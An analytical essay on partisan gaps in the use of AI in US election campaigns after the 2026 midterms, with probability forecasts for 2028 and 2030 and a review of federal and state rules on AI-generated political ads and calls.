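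The swing was too large for the vote effect of AI ads to be visible. If the ads had moved the Republican vote by 0.1 points in either direction, the party would still have lost almost all the same seats.

A fair test would compare how far the Republican vote has fallen since 2024 in similar races with many and with few Republican AI ads. The comparison is difficult because sponsors spend most where they expect a close contest or fear losing a seat. Candidates with many AI ads could therefore do worse than other Republicans even if every ad helped.

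There are also too few races to detect a small effect. If similar races typically differ by about 6 points for reasons unrelated to AI, a researcher would need more than 2,000 races in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 0.5-point effect on the margin, and there are only 435 House seats. With about 60 races in each group, the researcher could detect a 3-point effect. Careful work on the 2026 results might rule out a very large backlash, but it can't show whether AI ads gained or lost a few thousand votes.

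A party committee could learn much more by testing its own ads. It could show an AI-made ad in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional version in others, then survey voters in both. A single state contains many such areas, and the candidates, the economy and the president's popularity would be the same for both groups.

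## Making the forecast for 2028 and 2030

Election returns may never show how many votes a party gains from a lead in AI tools, so it is better to predict which party will use which tools and to give the effect on votes as a separate, small number. Past cases help predict how long each lead will last, provided the forecaster compares each AI tool with the right earlier technology.

### Matching each tool to a past case

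The best clue from past cases is what a party builds up by using a tool first. Democrats built up millions of donors through ActBlue, but using Twitter accounts first left a party with very little.

| AI tool | Closest past case | What the first party to use it builds up | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and coding assistants | House members' Twitter accounts | Some staff skill | Under two years |
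| Simulated voters | Technology-company staff in the 2016 campaigns | Little | Under two years |
| AI texting | Peer-to-peer texting and voter files | Records of what voters said | Two or three years for the software, longer for the records |
| Fundraising and donor selection | ActBlue's donors and the analytics teams | Giving histories and test results | Six years or more |
| AI-made ads | Pre-ticked donation boxes, a weak match | Little | Depends on whether a party wants them |

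Any campaign can rent AI texting software, as it could with peer-to-peer texting. But the chatbots also record what voters tell them, and a party that adds those answers to its voter file gives its next candidate data the other party can't buy.

Fundraising tools need records of who has given money and which appeals they answered. Democrats have more of these records because ActBlue has far more donors than WinRed. Even if both parties used identical software, Democrats would have more data to use with it.

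AI-made ads don't fit the record well because Democrats could have bought the same video software as Republicans in 2026 but mostly chose not to. The nearest parallel is the pre-ticked donation boxes of 2020. Both parties' fundraising platforms could offer them, but Trump's campaign relied on them far more heavily, and the dispute was about whether a campaign should use them at all. One short episode can't show how long such a difference between the parties lasts.

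Ahead of the midterms, the Republican consultant David Kanevsky told NOTUS that AI would make consultants more efficient in the background and would not show up in the ads voters see. AI did show up in the ads, but he may still be right that it matters most in the background if the longest-lasting leads come from data and donors.

### The lag in everyday use

In the March 2026 survey of political consultants, 64 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats used AI daily. The logits of these shares are 0.575 and −0.040, a difference of 0.615. Democrats are about seven months behind if use grows by one logit a year, and about fifteen months behind if it grows by half a logit a year.

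The consultants' answers support the faster rate. Daily use grew by about 1.1 logits a year between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, and weekly use by about 1.4. The slower rate is worth keeping because the two surveys sampled slightly different groups and because the last people to adopt a tool are often the most reluctant.

At either rate, the gap peaked at about 15 points in March 2026, so it should shrink even if Democrats keep trailing by the same amount of time.

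| Date | Growth in logits a year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | (survey) | 64% | 49% | 15 points |
| March 2028 | 1 | 93% | 88% | 5 points |
| March 2028 | 0.5 | 83% | 72% | 11 points |
| March 2030 | 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| March 2030 | 0.5 | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

The same calculation gives longer lags for the tasks in Anchor Change's survey of 68 campaign professionals.

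| Task | Republicans | Democrats | Lag at 1 logit a year | Lag at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails, appeals and speeches | 71% | 50% | 11 months | 21 months |
| Ad creative | 68% | 39% | 14 months | 29 months |
| Images, video or audio | 61% | 25% | 19 months | 37 months |

With about 30 people in each party, these lags could easily be off by a year. The order of the lags is more informative than their sizes, because the lag grows as the work becomes more visible to voters. For images and video, Democrats may have decided against using AI, rather than being slow to adopt it. If they are slow, about 70 percent of them should be making AI images by mid-2028, assuming adoption grows by one logit a year. If they have decided against it, the figure will still be near 25 percent, and the calculated lag will have grown by two years.

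The estimate for daily use could be wrong for three reasons. The survey was small, so the true gap could be much narrower or wider than 15 points. The formula assumes both parties adopt AI at the same speed, although Democrats caught up faster than that on Twitter. It also assumes that nearly everyone will end up using AI daily, and some Democratic firms may not.

"Daily use" will also stop being a useful measure as it nears 100 percent. By 2028, a consultant who asks a chatbot one question a day and another who runs a team of AI agents will both count as daily users. Republicans could lose their lead in the survey while still handing far more work to AI than Democrats do.

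The assumption most likely to fail is that AI is a single tool with a single adoption curve. Use of each new product starts near zero, and the party that moves first can open a new gap. If use of a product climbs from 20 to 80 percent in a year, the same seven-month lag produces a gap of about 40 points. Even a short lag can therefore hurt the trailing party if it spans a campaign. If AI phone agents take off in the spring of 2028, for example, Republicans could be far ahead all autumn, and Democrats could catch up just after election day.

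### Forces for and against a lasting Republican lead

A defeat can push a party to change its methods, but the Republicans, who lost in 2026, were already ahead in using AI. They don't seem to blame the tools for the loss. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads and had a lot left to try. Democrats won while mostly refusing to make such ads, so they have no recent defeat to blame on that choice. Republicans should therefore still make more AI ads than Democrats in 2028.

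Democrats also have a growing political reason to avoid AI ads, because many of them now campaign against the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) searched TV and radio captions and online ad libraries for phrases such as "big tech" and "data center" from July to October 2026. It found them in the paid advertising of 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones, across 136 races. The ads often blamed data centres for higher bills or tied Republicans to technology billionaires. The group cites estimates of $60 million in combined spending on such ads.

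Tech Oversight campaigns for tighter rules on the industry and wants Democrats to keep up the message. Its online search also prioritized groups that usually support Democrats, such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, so it probably missed more Republican ads than Democratic ones. The four-to-one ratio is likely too high, but it is believable that Democratic ads outnumbered Republican ones.

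The theme is spreading to the next presidential race. Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* that mentions of technology by 21 possible Democratic contenders nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases between January and mid-October 2026. Data centres and phone bans in schools came up most, so much of this was not about AI in campaigns. After the election, a Democratic group began work on an AI agenda for 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

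Some Democrats have made refusing to use AI ads part of their message. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's account of Democrats presenting the Republican ads as a sign that the party can't be trusted. A nominee who makes that argument in 2028 can't easily use similar AI videos.

Democrats may also conclude that the message worked. On election day, NBC News asked voters how much AI and data centres had influenced their vote for Congress. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that more than half called it a major or crucial factor, and that those voters favoured Democrats by 64 percent to 34. That doesn't show that the issue won votes, since people who already supported Democrats may have been more likely to call it important. Democrats may still repeat the message because they won while using it.

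Democrats are divided over how to handle AI. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report that strategists in three leading House races privately told Democratic candidates to avoid talking about AI regulation, for fear that technology groups would spend heavily against them. In April, *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026) described Democrats who wanted more AI-made content in the party's messaging because they thought the party had been slow to adapt to social media. Newsom, one of the 21 possible contenders who have been talking more about AI, also uses AI images more than any other prominent Democrat.

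Criticising the industry has done little to keep AI out of Democratic offices. A staff member for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, built a program called Caucus Pulse, largely with Anthropic's Claude. Mesa reports that the program went through 114,647 posts in about six weeks, tracked the party's factions and drafted lines for Jeffries to use against Republicans. Jeffries's office called the program a personal experiment and said he had not known about it or used its material.

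Caucus Pulse also suggests how AI could shorten the lag. In 2005 the DNC needed several years and millions of dollars to replace its voter database. One person with an AI coding agent can now build a useful internal tool as a side project, and Weigel found Democratic groups using AI to build campaign websites faster. This makes it much cheaper for a party to catch up on software, and it might reduce the $10 million that The Connector estimated Democrats would need to get newer voter-contact tools ready. Coding agents can't produce ten years of canvass records or a list of willing donors, so they should do much less to shorten leads built on data and donors. Republicans can also use the same agents to extend their lead.

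Investment and staff attitudes favour Democrats over the longer run. The progressive fund Higher Ground Labs has put far more money into campaign start-ups than its Republican counterpart, and Democratic professionals were more likely than Republican ones to expect AI to become essential. But the Democratic strategist Larry Huynh told Axios that there was "a lot of skepticism" among Democrats that he didn't see on the Republican side, so Democratic staff may put off using AI even if they expect it to matter.

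Party rules could shift the advantage either way, but they matter less than a party's data or investors because they are easy to change. The DNC, for example, could drop its ban on Claude and ChatGPT in a day.

The White House's own use of AI currently encourages other Republicans to use it. Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a fabricated video of Senator Jon Ossoff and defended it by saying his team was "doing it just like the White House." That example may end with Trump's term in January 2029. Republican voters' goodwill towards AI may also be fading, since Mills and Curi describe Republicans as caught between Trump's support for the industry and a worried base.

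Democrats will be out of the White House through the 2028 campaign, but that alone should hardly change the odds, because holding the White House has been a poor guide to which party leads in campaign technology. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) found no federal regulation of AI in politics, so federal law is not yet restricting either party's use of it.

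### Scoring an earlier forecast

In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, published in October 2025, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier expected the gap between the parties' use of AI to widen, "resulting in AI being predominantly used by one political side". They thought Republicans were best placed to benefit, and that the gap could become a systematic advantage if AI delivered even part of its promise in persuasion and strategy.

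They were right about advertising. The gap in AI ads widened during 2026, and the Republican side accounted for about nine-tenths of the spending.

They were wrong about AI as a whole. Nearly half of Democratic consultants used it daily. If the survey had reached equal numbers from each party, Republicans would have made up 57 percent of the daily users, a lead too small to justify the word "predominantly". In the small survey that Anchor Change published, 68 percent of Democrats used AI for research, compared with 58 percent of Republicans. No earlier survey had reported daily use by party, so it is impossible to say whether the gap in daily use widened.

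Their conditional claim about an advantage remains unresolved. Republicans lost heavily, but for reasons that would have hidden a small benefit from AI. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not be known until 2027 or later. It recalled that Trump's 2016 campaign had seemed far behind on advertising while it was spending heavily online.

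Sanders and Schneier also suggested, but did not predict, that Democrats could instead revive the attacks on technology wealth that Elizabeth Warren and Andrew Yang made in the 2020 primaries. Many Democrats did something similar in 2026, which helps explain why the party avoided AI ads.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Sanders and Schneier gave no probability, but suppose "we expect" meant 80 percent. They would score 0.04 on "Will Republicans account for most spending on AI ads?" and 0.64 on "Will Republicans make up at least two-thirds of the consultants who use AI daily?" The average, 0.34, is worse than always saying 50 percent, although they described the most visible trend of the cycle a year early.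 Their wording could mean either question, so a reader could score the same sentence as a success or a failure.

### Six forecasts

The probabilities below are original estimates based on judgement as well as the calculations shown. A question is void if its source publishes no suitable figure by the stated date.

There is a 60 percent chance that Republican candidates and groups will account for more than two-thirds of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2028 cycle.

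Republicans now account for about 90 percent of spending on AI-made ads. For that share to fall below two-thirds, Democrats would have to go from spending one dollar for every nine that Republicans spend to one for every two. They have little reason to do that, because they have just won while refusing to make these ads and their likely presidential candidates criticise the industry. The estimate isn't higher because this market could change a lot in two years, Democratic outside groups can act without the nominee's approval, and editors in both parties may come to use AI in nearly every ad.

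The Wesleyan Media Project's last estimate before 31 March 2029 will settle the question. The Democratic presidential primaries will give a good early sign. If Newsom or another leading candidate pays for openly AI-made ads and rivals don't attack that candidate for it, the probability should fall to about 40 percent.

**Daily use in 2028.** *How large will the gap between the parties be in the first American Association of Political Consultants survey after 1 January 2028 that reports daily AI use by party?* Republicans have a 25 percent chance of leading by at least 10 points and a 60 percent chance of leading by less. There is a 15 percent chance that Democrats will be level or ahead.

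These forecasts come from four weighted scenarios. The calculation assumes a sample of about 213 consultants, split evenly between the parties, so the gap in the survey could differ from the true gap by several points.

| By early 2028 | Weight | True gap | Chance the survey shows Republicans 10 or more points ahead | Chance it shows Democrats level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use grows by 1 logit a year in both parties | 50% | 5 points | 12% | 9% |
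| Use grows by 0.5 logits a year in both parties | 20% | 11 points | 54% | 3% |
| Democratic use levels off near 70 percent | 10% | 20 points | 97% | Under 1% |
| Democrats have caught up | 20% | None | 1% | 50% |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives about a 27 percent chance of a large Republican lead and a 15 percent chance that Democrats are level or ahead. A 2027 survey would be the best early evidence. If it shows Democratic use still below 60 percent, the third row should get much more weight.

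There is an estimated 45 percent chance that Democratic candidates and groups will account for at least 40 percent of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2030 cycle.

The 2030 forecast depends partly on the 2028 presidential election. If Democrats lose, they may decide that avoiding AI video was a mistake, and the chance is about 55 percent. If they win, it is about 35 percent, mostly because AI video may seem ordinary by then. If each party is equally likely to win the presidency, the overall chance is 45 percent. The Wesleyan Media Project would again supply the figure, by 31 March 2031. A losing party usually explains its defeat before it changes its spending, so the first months after the 2028 election will be informative. New limits on deceptive ads could also narrow the gap by restricting Republicans, even if Democrats are not persuaded to use AI video.

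There is a 60 percent chance that at least six of the ten AI campaign-software companies that receive the most money from federal campaigns and committees in the 2030 cycle will work mainly for Democrats. This forecast counts only companies founded since ChatGPT's release.

Democrats have more investors and more new firms, and after 2008 they turned a similar head start in analytics into a lead of six to eight years. The question leaves out AI tools built inside established companies, where Republicans do much of their development, so a yes answer would not prove that Democratic tools are better. Anyone can settle the question from the payments in Federal Election Commission records as of 31 March 2031, after checking whom each company serves. The estimate would be lower if a Republican fund of $10 million or more for campaign start-ups appeared, or if there were signs that campaigns were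 building their own tools with coding agents, because few new companies would then matter in either party.

**Small donors in 2030.** *Will WinRed receive at least half as much as ActBlue in the first half of October 2030?* Probability: 15 percent.

Comparing WinRed's receipts with ActBlue's tests whether AI can overcome a lead that rests on accumulated donors. WinRed received 35 percent as much as ActBlue in the comparable periods of both 2022 and 2024. To reach half, its receipts would have to rise 43 percent even if ActBlue's did not grow. AI can help find new donors, but both parties can use it for that, and ActBlue has a much larger donor record to search. The platforms' pre-election reports to the commission will show the result within weeks.

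If Republicans lose the White House in 2028 and WinRed's donors return in 2029, the estimate should rise to about 25 percent. A prosecution or court order that closes ActBlue would void the question, because the result would then not be evidence about AI.

There is a 10 percent chance that the largest randomised trial of AI ads or AI texting in a US general election published by 31 December 2030 will show that the campaign moved the vote in a candidate race by at least 1.5 points among the people it tried to reach.

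If a lead in AI let one party reach an extra tenth of all voters, an effect of 1.5 points among them would change the margin by 0.3 points, enough to decide a very close state. Earlier field experiments found an average effect of about 0.13 points from ordinary contact near a general election, which would change the margin by less than 0.03 points with the same extra reach. Most people also ignore campaign texts. The 10 percent estimate allows for the much larger effects, compared with older methods, found in trials where paid participants talked with chatbots. Forecasters should raise it if a campaign finds a way to hold long conversations with many voters who weren't paid to take part.

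### If the Republican lead lasts, or Democrats overtake

A lasting Republican lead would mean that Republicans account for more than two-thirds of AI ad spending in 2028 and lead by at least 10 points in daily use of AI. The estimated chance of both is 20 percent. It would be 15 percent if the two were unrelated, but a Democratic Party that becomes more hostile to AI would fall behind on both. In this case, Democratic candidates would promise to run campaigns without AI, their staff would avoid it in the office too because of the promise, and Republicans would adopt each new tool several months earlier. Republicans would keep the lead after Democrats changed their minds only if their use of AI had produced something lasting, such as better voter records from AI conversations.

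The Democrats could overtake the Republicans without winning the competition in AI ads. Both parties are likely to have crowded presidential primaries in 2028, in which many campaigns will try out tools and collect data. A long primary added data to the Democrats' shared voter file in 2008, while Republicans lost some of their defeated campaigns' data in 2016. If AI texting produces far more records than canvassing did, the party that keeps them will have better data for the autumn campaign, and its new firms will have more to work with.

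If the Democrats drew level in daily use by 2028 and had most of the leading AI campaign firms by 2030, there would be reasonable evidence that this had happened. The chance of both is about 12 percent. The Democrats could also take the lead in data while still trailing in daily use. That is more likely, but it would be harder to see because neither party publishes what its voter file contains.

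## Finding the periods when rules can still be made

The forecasts for 2028 and 2030 assume that election law stays roughly as it was in December 2026. Congress, the states, the AI companies and the parties could all change the rules, but only during governance windows, the periods when it is clear how a tool is being used but its users can't yet block a rule.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such periods are hard to use. Early on, people can easily control a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to reverse, since some would turn out to be wrong. Campaign technology is even harder to regulate because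 lawmakers won office with the tools they would be regulating.

### What a party expects to gain from having no rule

Suppose a lead in some AI tool gains the leading party V votes and loses the other party V votes. If nobody regulates the tool, a party that puts its chance of leading at p expects to gain pV − (1 − p)V, or (2p − 1)V, votes. A rule that ends the lead may also help both parties, for example by reducing the number of fabricated videos they have to answer. If that benefit is worth C votes to the party, the party should accept the rule when C is greater than (2p − 1)V.

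Suppose the party with the lead gains 10,000 votes and the other party loses 10,000. If Ames's party thinks it has an even chance of leading, it expects to gain nothing from going without a rule, so any shared benefit is reason enough to agree to one. If it puts its chance at 80 percent, it expects to gain 6,000 votes without a rule and should refuse any rule worth less than that to it. Boyd's party, with a 20 percent chance, expects to lose 6,000 votes and should want the rule even if it does no other good. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people agree on rules more easily when they can't tell how the rules will affect them.

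The formula leaves out a lot. If both parties are confident of leading, each will refuse a rule, even though one of them must be mistaken. Their decisions depend on how much they think the lead is worth, and field experiments suggest that consultants may overestimate this. The formula also ignores voters. If a practice helps both parties at voters' expense, C is negative and neither party wants a rule.

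### Four earlier windows

The dates below are judgements, especially for voter targeting.

| Use | Window opened | Window closed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning on the internet | September 2004, when a federal judge rejected the Federal Election Commission's (FEC) exemption for the internet | March 2006 | A narrow rule |
| Targeting voters with personal data | 2002, when Republicans put a national voter file into the field | About 2008, when both parties relied on such files | No federal limits |
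| Political ads on social media and search | September 2017, when Facebook disclosed Russian purchases of ads | By August 2023, when X dropped Twitter's ban on political ads | Company rules, but no federal law |
| AI voices in automated calls | 21 January 2024, when voters received fake calls from "Joe Biden" | 8 February 2024 | A ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |

The internet rule fits the formula best because neither party could be sure who would gain. Democrats had Howard Dean's online organising and the new ActBlue, while Republicans had just won two elections with better data. Bloggers on the left and right lobbied together against broad regulation. The FEC voted unanimously for a rule that covered paid ads on other people's websites and left blogs, emails and unpaid posts alone. Uncertainty helped the commissioners agree, but their rule regulated very little.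 The FEC did not settle how disclaimers should work on small online ads until December 2022.

Voter targeting is an exception. The lead in voter files changed hands between 2002 and 2008, so both parties had reason to be unsure who would lead next, yet Congress set no limits on targeting. Both parties wanted the data, and Hersh's finding that politicians design registration records to be useful in campaigns suggests that this shared interest mattered more than their rivalry. Federal law does bar anyone from using the donor names in FEC reports to ask for money, which protects campaigns from each other. In 2019, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed letting voters see and delete the data campaigns held on them, but the bill never received a vote.

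After 2016, technology companies could set rules for political ads without either party's consent. Facebook, Google and Twitter opened public archives of political ads in 2018. Twitter stopped taking political ads in November 2019, and from January 2020 Google let election advertisers choose audiences only by age, gender and postcode. Congress did not pass the Honest Ads Act, a 2017 bill that would have required similar archives. John McCain was at first its only Republican sponsor in the Senate. Company rules were easy to drop. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and the company, renamed X, was accepting political ads again the next year.

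The FCC restricted AI voice calls only 18 days after calls using an AI copy of Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. It ruled unanimously that AI voices are "artificial" under a 1991 law that generally requires callers to get consent. The harm was obvious, few campaigns used the method, and the law was already in force. The consultant behind the calls had worked for a rival Democrat, so neither party had a reason to defend them.

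In July of the same year, the FCC proposed that television and radio stations disclose AI content in political ads. This time the commissioners split 3 to 2 by party. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, argued that the agency lacked the authority and was interfering shortly before an election. The proposal never became a rule. Both cases involved the same agency and technology, which suggests that AI calls were easier to regulate because few people used them and an existing law covered them.

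### The law in December 2026

No federal rule deals specifically with AI in campaign ads. In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the FEC to apply its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deceptive AI depictions of candidates. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a rule and instead interpreted the ban as applying regardless of the technology used. The ban covers a candidate's campaign that pretends to speak for an opponent. It is much less clear that it covers an ad that shows a fabricated depiction of an opponent but names its real sponsor.

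Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC at the time, had argued that it should wait for Congress and first study how campaigns used AI. Waiting runs into the problem Collingridge described, that a technology's effects often become clear only once it is hard to control. By the time there was plenty of use to study, Republican groups had spent more than $100 million on AI ads. The FEC also lost its quorum in 2025, and it can't adopt a rule without the votes of four commissioners.

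Bills in Congress have made little progress. Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, proposed disclaimers on AI ads in 2023, but neither chamber voted on them, according to Political Bytes (2026). Klobuchar and the Republican Josh Hawley also wrote a bill to ban deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates. A Senate committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed requiring a spoken or written disclaimer, or an "AI" symbol similar to the copyright sign, on altered or simulated video or audio of candidates. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

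The states have done much more. The list compiled by Gueorguieva and colleagues shows one law in 2019 (Texas), three in 2023, sixteen in 2024 and six in 2025. The law firm Wiley counted more than 30 states by June 2026 in its guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Of the sixteen states that acted in 2024, each party controlled the legislature and governorship in seven, and the parties shared power in two. As far as researchers could tell, campaigns spent almost nothing on AI ads in that cycle, so neither party yet had a lead to protect. Legislators may also fear being the target of a deepfake, which would explain the even split regardless of which party led.

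Texas and Minnesota ban certain deceptive AI content near an election, and the other 24 states on the list require a label. In 16 of the 26 states, the law applies only during a set period, most often the last 90 days before an election. Penalties range from none in North Dakota and Nevada to up to five years in prison in Mississippi. Colorado also requires deepfakes to carry metadata recording the tool used and the date and time.

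Courts have struck down some of these laws. California's governor signed a broad one on 17 September 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody of Kamala Harris with an AI voice, sued. On 2 October a federal judge blocked almost all of it because it restricted too much protected speech. The law allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 the judge struck down the law, and also struck down a California law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content, because it conflicted with a federal law protecting platforms. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in early 2026. Minnesota's ban survived a first challenge in January 2025 on procedural grounds, so the ruling didn't settle whether the ban is constitutional.

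The federal government may also try to override state law. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to identify laws that make AI developers or users disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The order was aimed mainly at rules for AI companies, but critics make the same free-speech complaint about election disclaimers. Some Republicans disagree with Trump's approach to AI, most notably Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, according to ABC News.

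### What the rules have done

Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether the state laws changed how much AI content candidates published. They compared candidates in the same state before and after a law took effect, and accounted for national trends using candidates elsewhere in the same years. The estimates are on a transformed scale, so their direction and relative size are more informative than their exact values.

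| Candidates | Difference under a state law | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal (144 candidates) | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Overall, the laws had no detectable effect. Federal candidates published modestly less AI content under a state law, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show the laws caused the reduction. It could be due to chance, because three separate tests have about a 14 percent probability of producing at least one significant result when there is no real effect. The results for federal and state candidates are also too similar to show that the laws affected only one group. The list of laws also includes California's, most of which a judge had blocked a month before the 2024 election.

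The laws were not designed to reduce AI content in general. Most target deceptive depictions, which are often videos, and the study did not analyse video. A disclosure law succeeds if campaigns label their AI content, and the evidence on that is more discouraging. The researchers found only one statement about AI on all the campaign websites they searched, and no labels on the 505 X posts with images that their detector flagged. Some of those images were probably false alarms that needed no label.

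Paid ads carry disclaimers a little more often. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published in September, identified 164 AI ads, of which 31 percent carried a disclaimer. Those ads accounted for 22 percent of the spending. By October only 27 percent of 220 ads carried one. If the project only added ads to its list, about 8 of the 56 new ones, or one in seven, were labelled. The rate among all AI ads is probably lower still, because the project searches for disclaimers to find AI ads and so is more likely to miss unlabelled ones.

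An unlabelled ad can be legal, because many state laws cover only deceptive content or only the last weeks before an election, and some states have no law. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork for many of the missing labels. A label can also come late. Dale Leal reported that Ken Paxton's ad showing a fabricated James Talarico rewriting the Bible carried a notice at the bottom of the screen only from the 20-second mark.

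Even where a law applies, enforcement is slow. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. It shows AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walking through a park and having a conversation that makes both look bad. The ad names its sponsor but doesn't mention AI, although New York requires disclosure. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint with the Board of Elections in August. Oregon officials were investigating videos by Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, in what OPB (2026) called a test case for a two-year-old law, but he had already lost the May primary. An investigation that ends after the vote is too late to give voters the missing label, though it can still lead to a penalty for the campaign.

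Company rules have been just as patchy. OpenAI bars candidates from using its tools to generate ads. Yet 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for its subscriptions in the 2026 cycle, and two of them said in their filings that they had used the subscriptions for advertising, according to a Washington Post analysis quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). The others may have stayed within the rules, since a campaign can use ChatGPT for research or scheduling. In the summer, ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers when the Post's reporters asked for them, but in September it refused the same request. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate, then refused the same request later that day.

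The largest political customer in the Post's analysis, the Republican National Committee, had paid OpenAI roughly $9,700, so the company would lose almost no income by enforcing its ban. The platforms of 2016, by contrast, wanted campaigns' advertising money. The difficulty of telling a campaign's request from anyone else's seems to hold back enforcement. On 28 October, six days before the election, Parks (2026) reported the company's effort to catch violations in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*.

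### A calendar to November 2028

The right-hand column shows which measures would have to be in force, or at least settled, by each date to affect the 2028 campaign.

| Date | What happens | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | A new Congress meets, with Democrats running both chambers | New versions of the lapsed bills |
| January to June 2027 | Most state legislatures meet. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in 2028 | State disclosure laws |
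| Autumn 2027 | Presidential campaigns hire staff and choose software | Company policies and any pact between the parties |
| 1 January 2028 | Election-year spending begins | Spending reports that identify AI |
| Early 2028 | The first primaries and caucuses | Limits on AI calls and texts, and rules for the data they collect |
| 9 August 2028 | The last 90 days begin, when many state laws apply | Court rulings on any new state law |
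| 7 November 2028 | General election | |

The probabilities that follow are original estimates.

A law requiring disclosure of AI in campaign ads would help Democrats in 2028, because Republicans paid for about nine-tenths of the AI advertising in 2026. Republican committees would lose a cheap way to make ads. The party's Senate committee had made more than half a dozen AI ads by April 2026, according to Axios. A federal disclaimer law for AI ads has about a 5 percent chance of taking effect before the 2028 general election, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than Democrats have, and Trump opposes regulating AI. A law that started in 2029 would be easier to pass, since Republicans can't be nearly as sure of leading in AI advertising in 2030.

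The FEC could act without Congress if it had enough members, but it is slow. Its internet rule took effect 13 months after it published the proposal in April 2005. At that speed, a proposal published in January 2027 would take effect in February 2028, around the time of the first primaries.

States are more likely to act, and there is a 75 percent chance that at least three more will pass laws on AI in election ads in 2027. They should pass them by June. A court blocked California's law 15 days after the governor signed it, so a law passed in the summer of 2028 could be tied up in court for the whole campaign.

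The main objection is free speech. The Supreme Court upheld "paid for by" notices in *Citizens United* (2010), so a short label on realistic fabricated scenes has a fair chance of surviving. A ban, or a label that overwhelms a parody, has a much smaller chance. Consultants also argue that labels harm honest campaigns. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports a study by the consultants' own foundation, in which viewers distrusted an ad with an AI label even when the ad contained no AI. The foundation has a stake in this result because its members make ads, but an academic experiment that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite also found that voters thought less of candidates who disclosed AI. If these findings hold, few campaigns will label their ads voluntarily, and a rule that covers every trivial use of AI will mislead voters about ordinary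 ads. A rule limited to fabricated words and actions would avoid most of that problem.

Advertisers could also agree on their own standard. BBB National Programs' *Before the Ad Runs* promotes the Digital Advertising Alliance's principles for paid political ads as a uniform framework to supplement state rules, which vary. A voluntary standard could start at any time, but sponsors of deceptive ads would have the least reason to follow it.

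Gueorguieva and colleagues propose that campaigns itemise what they spend on AI and say what they use it for. Washington State already requires campaigns that run ads with synthetic media to disclose the vendor, the amount paid and the target audience. Neither party would clearly gain from spending reports, so agreement should be easier than on labels, and the Supreme Court has upheld mandatory reporting of campaign spending since 1976. Consultants could reasonably object that most office software now contains some AI and that they can't itemise every use. The reports would also miss the use of free chatbots. The FEC would need a quorum and a reason to act quickly, and the chance of a federal requirement by January 2028 is about 5 percent.

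The most promising window still open is for limits on AI calls and texts. Republicans were still planning persuasive AI phone agents in April 2026, and nobody knows which party would benefit more from them. The FCC proposed in August 2024 that AI callers identify themselves as AI. A rule in force by early 2028 would come before a presidential campaign could build its operation around such calls. Disclosure may do campaigns little harm, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI.

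Existing law has weak points. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that trial judges don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so a court could decide that an AI voice isn't "artificial." The FCC's 2024 ruling also covers only voices, which leaves out texting chatbots like the one Ace Parsi used. Texting vendors and small campaigns would object that a limit takes away a cheap way to reach voters. The American Association of Political Consultants has already challenged the ban on automated calls to mobile phones on free-speech grounds. In 2020 the Supreme Court kept the ban but removed an exception for collectors of government debt. There is about a 20 percent chance that by March 2028 a federal rule will require AI callers to identify themselves.

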